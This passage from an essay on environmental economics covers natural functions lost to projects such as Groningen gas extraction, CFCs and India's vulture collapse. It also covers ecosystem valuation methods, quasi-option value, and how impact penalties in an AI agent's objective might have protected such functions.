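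The government ended the project in 1999. The Jakarta Post's *Govt to revive ruined C. Kalimantan forest* (2007) reported that the government planned to rehabilitate 1.1 million hectares, and that an official conceded the project had not been based on any environmental study. Dutch and Indonesian specialists followed with a master plan in 2008. Workers can block a canal and raise the water table within a few seasons, which slows the loss of peat. But peat builds up by only about a millimetre a year, so replacing a metre takes roughly a thousand years. The area burned again in 2015 and 2019, and in 2020 the government again turned to it for new rice fields.

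### The Groningen gas field

The Groningen field lies about 3 kilometres below the farmland of the northern Netherlands. NAM, a joint venture of Shell and the company that became Exxon, discovered it in 1959 and began production in 1963. The gas heated most Dutch homes and brought the state a large income. Engineers saw the pressure in the rock as the force that pushed gas up the wells, but it also helped to hold up the ground.

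The gas fills the pores of a sandstone. The rock above presses down on that layer with about 65 megapascals (MPa), and the gas originally pushed back with about 35. The grains of sand carried the difference:

load on the grains = weight of the rock above − gas pressure.

The load was about 30 MPa at the start and rose above 55 MPa as the gas pressure fell below 10 MPa, although nothing had been added on top. The grains packed more tightly, the sandstone became thinner, and the surface sank by more than 30 centimetres at the deepest point. Many faults cut through the sandstone. Where one side of a fault compacts more than the other, stress builds up until the fault slips, and people at the surface feel an earthquake.

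NAM was forecasting subsidence by the early 1970s, and in 1983 it agreed with the province to pay for the consequences, such as changes to dikes and pumping stations. But it did not expect earthquakes. When one struck near the city of Assen in 1986, the geographer Meent van der Sluis blamed gas extraction, and NAM and the authorities rejected the idea. An official committee accepted the connection in 1993 but predicted only slight damage.

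On 16 August 2012, a magnitude 3.6 earthquake near the village of Huizinge led to thousands of damage claims. The following January, the State Supervision of Mines advised the government to cut gas production as much and as quickly as was realistic. Instead, production rose in 2013 to about 54 billion cubic metres, the most in decades. The Dutch Safety Board concluded in 2015 that until 2013 residents' safety had played no part in decisions about how much gas to extract. In 2023, a parliamentary inquiry put the total proceeds at about €363 billion for the state and €66 billion for the two oil companies.

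That year the government promised €22 billion over about thirty years for repairs, stronger houses and the region's economy. Production ended in October 2023, and a law closed the field for good in April 2024. The ground has not risen again, because most of the compaction is permanent. Gas is still moving from higher-pressure to lower-pressure parts of the field, and the faults were still producing earthquakes in 2025.

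### CFCs and the ozone layer

Household refrigerators of the 1920s often contained gases that could poison people if they leaked. In 1928 the chemist Thomas Midgley and his colleagues at General Motors found a replacement, chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were neither flammable nor toxic. Manufacturers later also used CFCs in spray cans, foams and air conditioners.

Nobody was trying to use the ozone layer, and the manufacturers of CFCs, gases used in refrigerators, gained nothing from destroying it. The farm agent, by contrast, removes the wetland to use the land. Physicists had known for decades that ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet light, which causes skin cancer and damages crops. They did not know that CFCs could affect the ozone. In 1973 James Lovelock and colleagues reported CFCs in the air over the Atlantic and judged that the gases presented "no conceivable hazard".

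The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland found the connection a year later. CFCs are so stable that nothing near the ground breaks them down, and they drift up for years until they reach the stratosphere. There, strong ultraviolet light splits off a chlorine atom, which starts a cycle:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂
ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The first reaction destroys an ozone molecule and the second releases the chlorine atom to start again, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. CFCs lasted long enough to reach the ozone layer because of the same stability that made them safe in a kitchen.

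Manufacturers disputed the theory, and the losses it predicted were gradual. In 1985 Joe Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin reported that October ozone over the British station at Halley Bay, Antarctica, had fallen by about a third since the 1960s. Nobody had foreseen that icy clouds over the pole would speed up the chlorine chemistry. NASA's satellite had recorded the low values too, but its software flagged readings below 180 units as suspect because no one had seen ozone that low. NASA's scientists were still checking them when the British paper appeared.

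Governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 to limit CFCs and later agreed to phase them out. Richer countries have since paid more than $4 billion into a fund that helps poorer ones switch to substitutes. Sunlight keeps making new ozone, so the layer can recover as the chlorine declines, but some CFCs last about a century. According to the United Nations' 2022 scientific assessment, ozone should return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world and around 2066 over the Antarctic. In 2025 NASA and the US weather agency NOAA ranked the Antarctic ozone hole as the fifth smallest since 1992.

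### Who knew what at the time

A single label for each project would hide too much, because the people in charge often knew about one function and not another.

| Resource and function | When the decision was made | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Aral: the fishery and the sea itself | knowingly sacrificed | |
| Aral: keeping salt off the fields, moderating the climate | known to some, uncounted | visible from the 1970s |
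| Aral: storing carbon in the seabed | unknown | measured in 2026 |
| Kissimmee: marsh and wildlife | known, apparently uncounted | restoration from 1999 |
| Kalimantan: storing water and carbon in peat | known, uncounted | admitted by 2007 |
| Groningen: holding up the surface | no forecast at first | accepted, with compensation, by 1983 |
| Groningen: keeping the faults from slipping | unknown | uncounted from 1993, knowingly sacrificed in 2013 |
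| Ozone: absorbing ultraviolet light | known, but not the threat from CFCs | threat known from 1974 |

Some of these judgements are open to dispute. If the Corps weighed the Kissimmee's wildlife against flood protection and still preferred the canal, the loss of that wildlife belongs in the same category as the loss of the Aral fishery. The Soviet planners did consider salt and climate, but a bad theory led them to give both almost no weight. In Groningen, the same function changed category twice as evidence accumulated, while gas extraction continued.

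Suppose an impact measure had penalized an agent in charge of Soviet irrigation for every metre the Aral Sea fell. The agent would have needed a gauge and a water balance, both of which existed, but no knowledge of salt crusts or buried carbon. Holding the sea level steady would have protected all three functions in the table. Similar penalties could have been based on changes in the number of days the Kissimmee floodplain spent under water and in the height of the water table in Kalimantan's peat.

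A penalty on changes in ozone would not have deterred anyone from making CFCs before 1974, because every model predicted no change. A penalty on the buildup of CFCs in the air would have deterred them, but the air contains many trace gases, and nobody had a reason to single out CFCs. In Groningen, extracting the gas lowered the pressure underground, so a penalty heavy enough to preserve that pressure would have ruled out extraction unless the company had pumped in another gas, such as nitrogen, to replace what it took.

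When people knowingly sacrifice a natural function, the difficulty lies with whoever sets the penalty. Planners who believed river water was worth far more on cotton than in the Aral Sea would have chosen a small penalty weight λ, and the agent would have drained the sea as they did.

### The objection that these are hand-picked disasters

All five cases are famous because they went wrong. Someone could as easily choose five conversions of nature that went well, and one of the best known is in the Netherlands. In 1932 Dutch engineers closed off the Zuiderzee, a shallow inlet of the North Sea, with a 32-kilometre dam. Over the next decades they drained about 1,650 square kilometres of its bed. The dam protects the surrounding coast from storm floods, the remaining water became a large freshwater reservoir, and more than 400,000 people live on the new land in the province of Flevoland. The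 American Society of Civil Engineers named the Dutch sea defences, including this project, among the seven wonders of the modern world.

The Dutch dam across the Zuiderzee also destroyed a working herring and anchovy fishery. The loss was expected, as it was at the Aral Sea, and parliament passed a law in 1925 to support the fishing families. The planners also looked for effects outside the project. A committee under the physicist Hendrik Lorentz spent eight years calculating how the dam would alter tides and storm surges along the neighbouring coast, and the government changed the dam's route on its advice.

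They still missed that the inlet's water was holding up the groundwater in the neighbouring farmland, which fell when they drained the Noordoostpolder right up to the old shore. The mistake was small and early enough for them to learn from it, and they left a strip of lakes between the old land and the later polders.

Five disasters cannot show how often such projects fail. Nobody has counted the conversions that caused no trouble, so the failure rate could be five in ten or five in ten thousand. The warnings are weak evidence for the same reason. Experts raised the alarm before the damage in Kalimantan, Florida and Central Asia, but these cases show only that warnings preceded some disasters, and a decision maker needs to know how often warnings come true. To estimate a failure rate, a researcher would have to start, before looking at any results, by listing every project that a set of governments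 approved in some period, and then judge them all by the same standard. The survey of wetland studies by Bullock and Acreman comes closer to this than any set of case histories.

The selection can also mislead in the other direction. A project counts as a success when nobody has noticed a serious loss, but some losses go unnoticed for a long time. Anyone assessing the Aral Sea's carbon in 1990 would have recorded no damage, because no one had measured it. Some drained marshes now considered successes may have similar losses that no one has looked for.

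A single well-documented case is enough to disprove a general rule, however, and these five cases disprove several rules that planners relied on. A new canal caused harm after decades of harmless irrigation, and a substance that was safe wherever people handled it proved unsafe elsewhere. The Dutch groundwater case shows that even careful planners who had spent years calculating side effects could discover what a body of water was doing only after they had removed it.

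## How do economists value natural functions that nobody pays for?

When Soviet planners valued the Aral Sea, they counted its fish but gave almost no weight to its effects on salt and climate, which nobody bought or sold. Environmental economists have since developed ways to estimate the monetary value of such functions. The agent's designers could include a good estimate for the wetland beside the town in its objective, or use the estimate to help choose the penalty strength λ.

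### Use, existence and intrinsic value

The *use value* of a natural system comes from what people do with it or gain from it. Cutting reeds in the wetland is a direct use. When the wetland holds back a flood, the town uses it indirectly, and residents benefit whether or not they know it.

*Non-use value* is the value people place on a resource apart from any use of it. For example, people may want a marsh or a canyon to go on existing even though they never expect to see it, which economists call existence value. John Krutilla argued in 1967 that the survival of a great natural wonder was part of many people's real income, so a calculation that ignored it was incomplete.

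*Intrinsic value* is the worth a thing has in itself, even if nobody cares about it. Economists cannot measure this, because their methods estimate what people would give up to keep something. They do recognize *quasi-option value*, the extra worth of delaying an irreversible choice when people expect to learn more in the meantime.

### Estimating a price

Economists use *revealed preference* methods to infer a value from what people already pay. If houses beside the wetland sell for $10,000 more than similar houses elsewhere, buyers apparently value the view or the birds by about that much. Economists also look at what visitors spend on travelling to a place. These methods miss any benefit that buyers and visitors don't know about, which might include the wetland filling the town's wells.

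*Stated preference* methods, which use surveys, are the main way to estimate existence value. After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, economists working for the state asked American households what they would pay to prevent another such spill, and estimated a total of about $2.8 billion. Answers to questions like this can change surprisingly little with quantity. In a 1993 study by William Desvousges and colleagues, people offered an average of $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000.

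Flood storage is easier to value through costs. *Replacement cost* is the price of doing the same job by other means, and *avoided damage* is the harm that would occur if nobody did it. Suppose the wetland covers 40 hectares and can hold 200,000 cubic metres of flood water. Its replacement cost is the $400,000 a year that the town would pay for a concrete basin of the same capacity, with construction costs spread over the basin's life.

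To find the avoided damage, an engineer estimates how often storms come and what they would do to the town:

| Storm | Chance in any year | Damage with the wetland | Damage without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 10% | none | $2 million |
| Severe | 1% | $20 million | $25 million |

With the wetland, expected damage is 0.01 × $20 million, or $200,000 a year. Without it, expected damage is 0.1 × $2 million + 0.01 × $25 million, or $450,000 a year. The wetland therefore prevents $250,000 of damage a year. If the drained land would earn the farming company $20,000 a year from wheat, draining it would benefit the company but leave everyone else worse off.

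The basin would cost $400,000 a year and prevent only $250,000 in flood damage, so a sensible town would accept the floods, and the wetland's flood storage is worth $250,000 a year. If the town and its flood damage both doubled, the basin would be worth building, and losing the wetland would cost the town $400,000 a year, the price of the basin. Replacement cost is a fair measure only when the substitute does the same job and people would pay for it.

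The value also depends on the town, because the same wetland upstream of empty land would store just as much water but prevent no damage. Both calculations began with an engineer who already knew that the wetland stored flood water. Costanza, de Groot and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in the global value of ecosystem services*, point out that methods like these don't rely on the public's understanding. To value a coastal marsh as storm protection, researchers combine storm tracks, past damage and the location of buildings. Most residents could not do this, and even an analyst who can still has to know which function to look for.

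### India's vultures

Before the 1990s, India may have had more than 50 million vultures. They can reduce a dead cow to bones within 40 minutes, and their stomach acid kills most bacteria. Farmers relied on them to remove carcasses for free. In 1994, farmers began giving their cattle the painkiller diclofenac, after a patent expired and cheap versions came on the market. The drug does not harm cattle or people, but vultures that eat even small residues of it in a carcass die of kidney failure. Their numbers fell by over 95% within a few years, and researchers did not identify the cause until 2004.

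In *The Social Costs of Keystone Species Collapse*, Frank and Sudarshan (2024) estimated how many people died because the vulture population collapsed. They explain in an appendix that they had no vulture counts by district because people had always seen the birds as "too numerous to count". They used maps of the birds' ranges instead, after confirming with data on North American species that such maps predict numbers well.

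They then compared death rates in districts with much vulture habitat and districts with little, before and after 1994. This design, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the low-habitat districts from the change in the high-habitat districts, which cancels out anything that affected both groups equally. It assumes that death rates in the two groups would have followed parallel paths if the vultures had survived. The rates did follow parallel paths between 1988 and 1993, which makes the assumption more plausible.

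After 1994, death rates in the two groups diverged. In 153 districts with complete records, the loss of the vultures added an estimated 0.48 deaths a year per 1,000 people between 2000 and 2005, an increase of 4.7% on the national death rate. This estimate allows for a separate steady trend in deaths in each state, and without those trends it rises to 1.26. In a wider sample of 324 districts with less complete records, the estimate with state trends drops to between 0.16 and 0.26 and is too imprecise to rule out zero, although the increase in urban areas remains clear. India's registration system also missed about half of all deaths, so the results depend on the missing share having changed similarly in both groups.

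Other evidence fits the explanation. Dogs and rats leave flesh on a carcass and spread disease, and some owners dump dead animals in rivers. Sales of rabies vaccine climbed after 1996, and faecal bacteria in urban water more than doubled relative to districts with little vulture habitat. In the main analysis, deaths rose more in places with more livestock. But officials did not systematically count feral dogs until 2012, so nobody can confirm that their numbers grew when the vultures disappeared.

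Frank and Sudarshan estimated that the loss of the vultures caused 104,386 extra deaths a year. They valued each death at $665,000, a figure economists derive from what Indians will give up for small reductions in their risk of dying, which brings the damage to $69.4 billion a year. They also considered replacing the vultures with incinerators, each of which can handle 5,480 cattle carcasses a year for about $139,000. India has about 30 million dead cows to dispose of each year, so it would need roughly 5,500 incinerators, at a total cost of about $768 million a year, or about a ninetieth of the damage.

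If India had built the incinerators and farmers had used them, the vultures' disposal of cow carcasses would have been worth roughly what the machines cost. But India built very few, and one in Delhi went unused for years because nobody brought carcasses to it. Valuing the vultures at replacement cost would have underestimated the loss that followed by a factor of ninety.

People knew that vultures cleared carcasses and that ozone absorbed ultraviolet light. In both cases, they did not know that a product they considered safe would destroy what protected them. Penalizing a fall in vulture numbers would have required counting the birds regularly, and preventing the collapse with such a penalty would also have required testing the drug on vultures. Frank and Sudarshan think it plausible that routinely testing chemicals on species with such important roles would have avoided the collapse.

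### North America's bats

Many North American bats eat insects that damage crops. Since 2006 an invasive fungus has been killing them in their caves by causing white-nose syndrome. *The economic impacts of ecosystem disruptions* (Frank, 2024) used the disease's gradual spread, much like the loss of the vultures, to compare counties where bats had died off with counties that the disease had probably not affected. Farmers in the affected counties increased their insecticide use by 31.1%, and infant mortality there rose by 7.9%. The disease affected 245 counties between 2006 and 2017, according to Mongabay's *When bats die farmers use more pesticides infant deaths rise study shows* (2024), and the University of Chicago puts the toll at more than 1,000 infant deaths.

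Frank notes that earlier research had valued the bats at billions of dollars a year in avoided crop losses. Farmers replaced the bats with insecticide, so its price is a replacement cost that people actually paid. That price would understate the bats' value if the insecticide also harmed people. The study's estimates for the whole period are $26.9 billion in lost revenue and pesticide costs for farmers, and another $12.4 billion for the infant deaths.

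In *Bats, bugs, and babies*, Marx-Stoelting, Tralau and colleagues (2025) reject the conclusion about infants. They object that Frank linked the disease to insecticide use and, separately, to infant deaths, but never tested whether deaths rose with insecticide use. For most individual years, the margin of error on the change in infant deaths includes zero, and the result becomes statistically significant only when the years are grouped in pairs. The estimated effect on deaths also fell between the fourth and fifth years after the disease appeared, while insecticide use kept rising. County averages cannot show which babies were exposed, and a confirmed case of the disease is a poor measure of how many bats a county lost.

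A comparison of counties that doesn't measure insecticide could still show that losing bats raised infant mortality, but not that insecticide was the reason. The wide margins of error are a more basic problem because they leave the size of the effect in doubt. Each county's infant mortality records are confidential, which makes the result harder to check.

Frank came across the subject by chance while procrastinating on a government website, according to The New York Times' *Surprising New Research Links Infant Mortality to Crashing Bat Populations* (2024). Both wildlife studies also needed a sudden loss that hit some places harder than others, because economists had nothing to compare while the animals were still common everywhere.

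### A price for the whole biosphere

In 1997 the ecological economist Robert Costanza and colleagues tried to value all the world's ecosystems. Their paper, *The value of the world's ecosystem services and natural capital*, covers 17 services, such as flood control and pollination, in 16 types of ecosystem. It estimates their total value at $16 trillion to $54 trillion a year. The average, $33 trillion, was more than the world's economic output at the time. According to Zimmer (2014), the work led many governments to start considering ecosystem services in environmental policy.

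The method is known as benefit transfer. Researchers collect published values for one type of ecosystem, average them to get a value per hectare, and multiply that by the ecosystem's global area in hectares. For example, the 2014 update values swamps and floodplains at $25,681 per hectare a year and counts 60 million hectares of them, which gives about $1.5 trillion a year. The total for all ecosystem types in 2011 is $125 trillion a year in 2007 dollars, compared with a world GDP of about $75 trillion.

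Applied to the 40 hectares beside the town, the average gives about $1 million a year for all services together. But adding up the lowest published values for each service of inland wetlands gives about $120,000 a year for the same land, and adding up the highest gives $4.2 million. Costanza and colleagues report that a statistical model with 16 variables, including wetland type, the country's population and the valuation method, explained less than half of the variation in values. The average can indicate that a wetland is worth investigating, but it is too imprecise for a designer to use in setting λ.

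The values per hectare also changed greatly between the two estimates. Tidal marshes and mangroves went from about $14,000 a year to about $194,000, largely because new studies had measured how they reduce storm damage, control erosion and treat waste. Coral reefs went from about $8,000 to about $352,000 for similar reasons. The assumed loss of 34 million hectares of reef between 1997 and 2011 comes to $0.3 trillion a year at the old values and $11.9 trillion at the new ones. Someone using the 1997 figures would have given reefs a small fraction of the protection that the later figures justify.

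The 2014 table gives no value for desert, tundra, or ice and rock, so they count as zero in the total, though together they cover more than a quarter of the world's land.

The economist Michael Toman called the 1997 total "a serious underestimate of infinity". Nobody could survive without ecosystems, so no sum of money could compensate people for losing them, and a finite total seems to have no clear meaning. Costanza and colleagues reply that agriculture makes up a modest share of GDP, although the economy would collapse without it. They say their figure, like the one for agriculture, describes a contribution under present conditions, not the cost of losing everything.

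This is a fair answer to Toman, but it limits what the figure can be used for. A value per hectare measured while wetlands are common is a poor guide to the loss of the last ones, which may be worth far more, or to the value of a hectare with no town downstream. Costanza and colleagues compare their method with GDP, which also multiplies prices by quantities. But GDP mostly uses prices that people have paid, while their method uses estimates from places that researchers chose to study. They describe the global total as a way to raise awareness rather than to inform a particular decision, and recommend more detailed local models for planning.

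Other critics objected that people cannot be willing to pay more than they earn, so the total cannot exceed world income. Costanza and colleagues answer that not all their values measure willingness to pay, and that many benefits never pass through a market. Another concern is double-counting. If a marsh cleans the water in which fish grow, adding the value of clean water to the value of the fish counts part of the water's contribution twice. Costanza and colleagues cite a computer model that simulates how services depend on one another. Its estimate of the services' value was about 4.5 times world output in 2000, but a larger total from a different method doesn't show that the simpler sum is free of double-counting.

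Some conservationists object to putting a price on nature because it may encourage people to treat nature as something to sell. Costanza and colleagues respond that most of these services are public goods, for which ordinary markets work badly. They add that every decision to drain or keep a marsh already implies a value for it, and they would prefer that value to be visible.

### Official accounts

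In March 2021 the United Nations Statistical Commission adopted a common framework for national statistics on ecosystems, the System of Environmental-Economic Accounting—Ecosystem Accounting (SEEA EA). It works like a set of company books, with opening and closing balances for each period. If the farm agent drained the wetland, the entries would change as follows:

- The *extent* account would show 40 hectares of wetland at the start of the year and none at the end, with 40 more hectares of cropland.
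- The *condition* account, which describes an ecosystem's quality, would show a falling water table and drying peat as the drainage took effect.
- The *physical flow* account would show less flood protection, measured for instance in the number of homes protected.
- The *monetary flow* account would put a price on that lost protection, such as the $250,000 a year of avoided damage.

A further account gives the ecosystem itself a monetary value, based on the services it should provide in future.

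The commission adopted the physical accounts as an international standard. Countries could not agree to give the monetary chapters the same status, so these are recommended principles. The monetary accounts use *exchange values*, the prices services would sell for if there were a market for them, so the results can be compared with GDP. They therefore leave out any benefit people receive beyond the price, as well as existence value and intrinsic value.

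When the commission adopted the framework, the UN counted 34 countries compiling ecosystem accounts experimentally, and by 2023 the number had risen to about 40. Many of them compile only some of the accounts. A 2024 European Union law requires member states to compile ecosystem accounts, with the first figures due at the end of 2026.

The condition account may best protect functions that nobody has identified, because a statistician can record the height of a water table without knowing everything the water table does. An agent that kept the recorded height steady would protect the aquifer under the town even if nobody had valued it. The monetary account can include only services that someone has already identified and priced.

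Both kinds of account cover living systems better than rock. The framework classifies caves and underground waters as ecosystems, and it lists protection from landslides and erosion as a service. But it defines ecosystem services as contributions that depend on ecological processes. This excludes minerals, fossil fuels and wind, which countries record separately as *abiotic flows* if they include them.

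An older UN standard, the SEEA Central Framework of 2012, covers mineral and energy deposits. It measures how much of a deposit remains and values it by the income its owner can expect from extraction. It excludes the atmosphere as an asset on the grounds that the stock of air is too large to measure meaningfully, so it has no account for the ozone layer either. For the Groningen field, it would record the remaining gas and the money that gas could earn, but not the pressure that held up the surface and kept the faults from slipping.

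## Is it worth keeping a resource before its value is known?

Statisticians can price a wetland's flood protection only after someone discovers that the wetland provides it. But economists have an argument for keeping a resource before anyone knows what it is worth. If people expect to learn more about the resource and cannot undo its loss, they may do better to keep it for now, even if it is probably worthless.

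### From an unvisited park to an irreversible choice

Burton Weisbrod made an early version of the argument in *Collective-Consumption Services of Individual-Consumption Goods* (1964). He imagined a private owner of Sequoia National Park who charges each visitor the most that visitor would pay. By ordinary economic reasoning, the park should close if this revenue doesn't cover its costs. Weisbrod objected that some people who have never visited would pay to keep the chance of a visit, and the owner has no way to charge them. Economists came to call the amount these people would pay *option value*. Weisbrod expected it to matter most for things that people buy rarely and unpredictably, and that would be very expensive to bring back.

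Reiling and Anderson (1980), in *The Relevance of Option Value in Benefit-Cost Analysis*, trace the dispute that followed. Millard Long argued that option value was only consumer's surplus, the ordinary benefit to future visitors, under another name. Cotton Lindsay defended Weisbrod and compared option value to an insurance premium. Reiling and Anderson add that if a park has an option value, whatever a developer would build there may have one too.

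*Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) reports that option value in Weisbrod's sense depends on how people feel about risk, and that economists now generally agree it can be negative. A cautious person may not want to make a definite payment now for a visit they may never make. So this kind of option value gives no general reason to favour preservation.

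In the *American Economic Review* article that introduced existence value, Krutilla (1967) warned about how separate decisions add up. A public agency that considers one wild river at a time, and always builds the reservoir that most people want, can eventually leave canoeists with no wild rivers. Krutilla also pointed out that people can develop a preserved place later but usually cannot restore a developed one. He expected technology to keep finding substitutes for raw materials but not for unique landscapes.

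Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, expressed this asymmetry mathematically. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered whether to route a ring road around Paris through public forests. Both works examine the common shortcut of replacing an uncertain future benefit with its average. A planner who does this makes irreversible choices too often, even if indifferent to risk. Arrow and Fisher called the value this shortcut leaves out *quasi-option value*.

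### The wetland over two periods

Suppose the farming company can drain the wetland now or wait one period. Draining now earns 3 in period 1 and 6 in period 2, while draining later earns only the 6. A plant that grows only in this wetland has a 0.25 probability of yielding a drug. If it does, a wetland kept through period 2 is worth 20, and otherwise it is worth nothing. A drained wetland cannot recover in time. Researchers can study the plant during period 1 and report before the company has to choose again.

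| Plan | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Drain now | 3 + 6 | 9 |
| Keep the wetland for good | 0.25 × 20 | 5 |
| Wait, but learn nothing | the larger of 5 and 6 | 6 |
| Wait, learn, then choose | 0.25 × 20 + 0.75 × 6 | 9.5 |

The best plan is to wait and learn, although the wetland has a 75% chance of being worthless. If the plant yields a drug, the company keeps the wetland, and if not, it drains the wetland and earns 6. Without the research it would have to make the same choice in both cases.

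The quasi-option value is the difference that learning makes to someone who waits:

E[max(keep, drain)] − max(E[keep], E[drain]) = 9.5 − 6 = 3.5.

This difference is never negative, because a person who learns something can always ignore it. Waiting to learn can also have a positive expected value when keeping the resource for good has a negative one. Suppose the wetland without a drug would be worth −20 in period 2, because its mosquitoes would spread a disease. Keeping it for good would then have an expected value of −10, but waiting to learn would still be worth 9.5, because the company would drain the wetland before the harm occurred.

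If p is the probability of a drug, waiting is better when 20p + 6(1 − p) > 9, or when p exceeds 3/14 (about 0.21). An agent that assigns the drug a probability of zero compares 9 with 6 and drains the wetland, which is the correct calculation given its belief. The threshold also depends on the drug's value. If the drug were worth 306 instead of 20, a probability just above 1% would be enough, so anyone who can assume a large enough value can justify keeping almost anything.

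Economists use the term quasi-option value for two different quantities. Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, define it as the value of learning for someone who has already decided to wait, which is 3.5 here. But without the research the company would have drained the wetland and earned 9, so the research improves its prospects by only 0.5. OECD's *Quasi-option value* uses the term for this smaller gain. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, shows that the option value used in finance also measures a net gain, which is again 0.5 in this example. Fisher had treated the financial and environmental versions as equivalent. The company should give up at most 3.5 of income in period 1 to wait, and pay at most 0.5 for the research.

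Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, describe the 3.5 as a shadow tax on development. A planner who forgets about learning values draining now at 9 and waiting at 6, and so drains. Subtracting the tax lowers the value of draining now to 5.5, which is less than 6, so the planner waits.

This tax resembles an impact penalty, but it applies only to draining before the research is finished. A single charge of 3.5 for draining in either period wouldn't cause a delay, because draining now would earn 5.5 and draining later would earn 2.5. A penalty of 4 for each period that the land stays drained does cause a delay, because draining now earns 9 − 8 = 1 and draining later earns 6 − 4 = 2. Even an agent that sees no value in the wetland therefore waits. It then drains the wetland in period 2, unless somebody has used the delay to study the plant and changed the agent's objective. The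 future-task method, which rewards an agent for keeping possible later tasks achievable, uses a similar idea.

### A wild relative of maize

Fisher and Hanemann apply the method to a wild relative of maize that botanists found in the 1970s in a remote mountain range in Jalisco, Mexico. The plant grows back every year and is immune to several major maize viruses. Breeders hoped to use it to develop a crop that farmers would not have to replant.

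Fisher and Hanemann assumed a 25% chance that preserving the plant's habitat would bring any benefit, with a maximum of $6.82 billion. They gave development a 90% chance of bringing some future benefit, with a maximum of $7 billion. The expected future benefits were $0.763 billion for preservation and $3.111 billion for development. The quasi-option value was still $328 million, so developing the land at once would make sense only if its immediate benefits exceeded those of preservation by more than that amount. A planner who ignored the chance of learning would have developed the land for any immediate gain.

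The probabilities are assumptions, and the land was an obvious example because the plant had already been found there. Fisher and Hanemann concede that this is "cheating" and suggest treating the calculation as if it were made in 1976, the year before the discovery. But a planner in 1976 would have had little reason to pick that mountain range over hundreds of others. Fisher (1987), in *Aspects of Species Extinction*, acknowledges that not every piece of land contains a valuable species, so people can only make statistical estimates of what they lose.

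*Valuing Biodiversity for Use in Pharmaceutical Research* calculates the most that a drug company would pay to save one more species, and finds the amount modest even under favourable assumptions. An extra species is unlikely to contain a useful chemical if the chemical is rare, and if it is common, researchers can find it in another species. This reasoning is much weaker for a function tied to a place, such as refilling the town's wells, because a wetland a hundred kilometres away cannot do the same job.

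Few researchers have estimated quasi-option values for real decisions. The OECD chapter describes a study of tropical forest in Costa Rica, in which uncertainty justified keeping more forest, but mattered much less than counting the forest's benefits to the rest of the world and its rising value as forest grows scarcer. In a survey of 158 people about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa, the value of being able to wait a year and learn more was over 75% of what people would pay on average. There, the chance to learn was a reason to delay an environmental improvement, since money spent on a clean-up is also hard to recover.

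### When waiting is a mistake

Waiting has no advantage if nobody will learn anything. In the example, the company would give up 3 in period 1 and then drain the wetland anyway. Research may also end without an answer. If the study has a probability q of settling the question in time, waiting is worth 6 + 3.5q. This exceeds the 9 from draining immediately only when q is above 6/7, or about 86%.

The case for waiting also depends on how hard the damage is to undo. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, observes that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs in one direction, but this calculation depends on the cost of restoring the lost function. If the company could restore the wetland completely at the start of period 2 for less than 12, it would do better to drain now and restore the wetland only if the plant proved valuable. Restoration can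 be expensive and incomplete, though, as it was on the Kissimmee.

Sometimes development itself provides the information. An oil company may have to drill off the coast of California to find out whether there is enough oil to sell. Fisher and Hanemann agree with earlier critics that this strengthens the case for some development, but they argue that biologists can usually study a species without developing its habitat.

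Some functions may be harder to study in this way. Engineers might have to drain a corner of the wetland and watch the water level to learn how it feeds the town's wells. If draining a tenth of the land revealed the answer, and all values were proportional to area, the company could expect 0.9 from that tenth and 8.55 from the rest. The total of 9.45 is more than the 9 it would get from draining everything or the 6 it would get from waiting without learning. But a small trial can mislead, as decades of harmless irrigation did around the Aral Sea.

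Delay can also cause irreversible damage. The OECD chapter gives the example of global warming, where acting early commits money that can't be recovered, but waiting allows more irreversible warming. The ozone layer presented a similar choice, because CFCs kept building up in the air while people debated the theory. In such cases people must compare two irreversible losses, and they can't tell which is worse from the value of learning alone.

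In 1980 Larry Epstein proved that better information favours the more flexible choice if a certain condition is met. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that this effect holds more widely than economists had recognized, but that it fails when people have a low elasticity of intertemporal substitution, meaning they strongly prefer steady consumption over time. This may be because better information improves their future prospects, so they consume more now to keep their standard of living steady.

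The two-period calculation also treats the choice as all or nothing. This is reasonable if every hectare is worth the same, but the last hectares of a marsh may be worth far more than the first. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) shows that some of the conclusions change when people can develop any fraction of the land.

### A rule that needs no probability

Twelve years before Weisbrod's article, the agricultural economist Siegfried von Ciriacy-Wantrup proposed a simpler way to protect resources such as soil, water, plants and animals. *Siegfried Von Ciriacy-Wantrup and His Safe Minimum Standard of Conservation* (Vaughn, 1997) traces the proposal to his 1952 book on resource conservation. These resources can renew themselves, but below a level he called the *critical zone*, recovery becomes impossible or far too expensive. He recommended keeping every such resource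 above that zone, and he expected this to cost little in most cases if people acted in time.

*Endangered Species and Uncertainty* (Bishop, 1978) made the *safe minimum standard* a rule for public decisions: avoid extinction unless the social costs are unacceptably large. An agency that followed a similar rule for the wetland would need to know that keeping it permanently costs 9, but not the probability of a drug or the drug's value. It would also need to know roughly where the critical zone began, which can be difficult. In India, nobody was counting vultures closely enough to notice when their numbers approached that zone.

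The rule doesn't define "unacceptably large". An agency willing to give up 10 would keep the wetland, one willing to give up only 8 would drain it, and both could claim to follow the standard. Bishop treats the limit as a question of how to share benefits and costs between generations. Resources' *The Difficulty in Defining Sustainability* describes it as a line that society draws between a moral duty to preserve nature and ordinary trade-offs. Both answers leave the choice to politics, and a designer who wrote the rule into an AI agent's objective would still have to choose a number for the limit.

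The Tellico Dam in Tennessee shows how unsettled that line can be. In 1978 the US Supreme Court stopped the nearly finished dam because it threatened the snail darter, a small fish protected by the Endangered Species Act. Congress then created a committee with the power to permit extinctions when a project's benefits were great enough. The committee unanimously refused to exempt the dam, but Congress exempted it in 1979. Biologists later found snail darters in other rivers, and in 2025 researchers concluded that the fish was not a separate species.

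Supporters of the safe minimum standard once hoped to justify it with game theory, treating the decision as a game against nature in which people minimize their largest possible loss. But Ready and Bishop found in *Endangered species and the safe minimum standard* that two equally plausible games give opposite answers.

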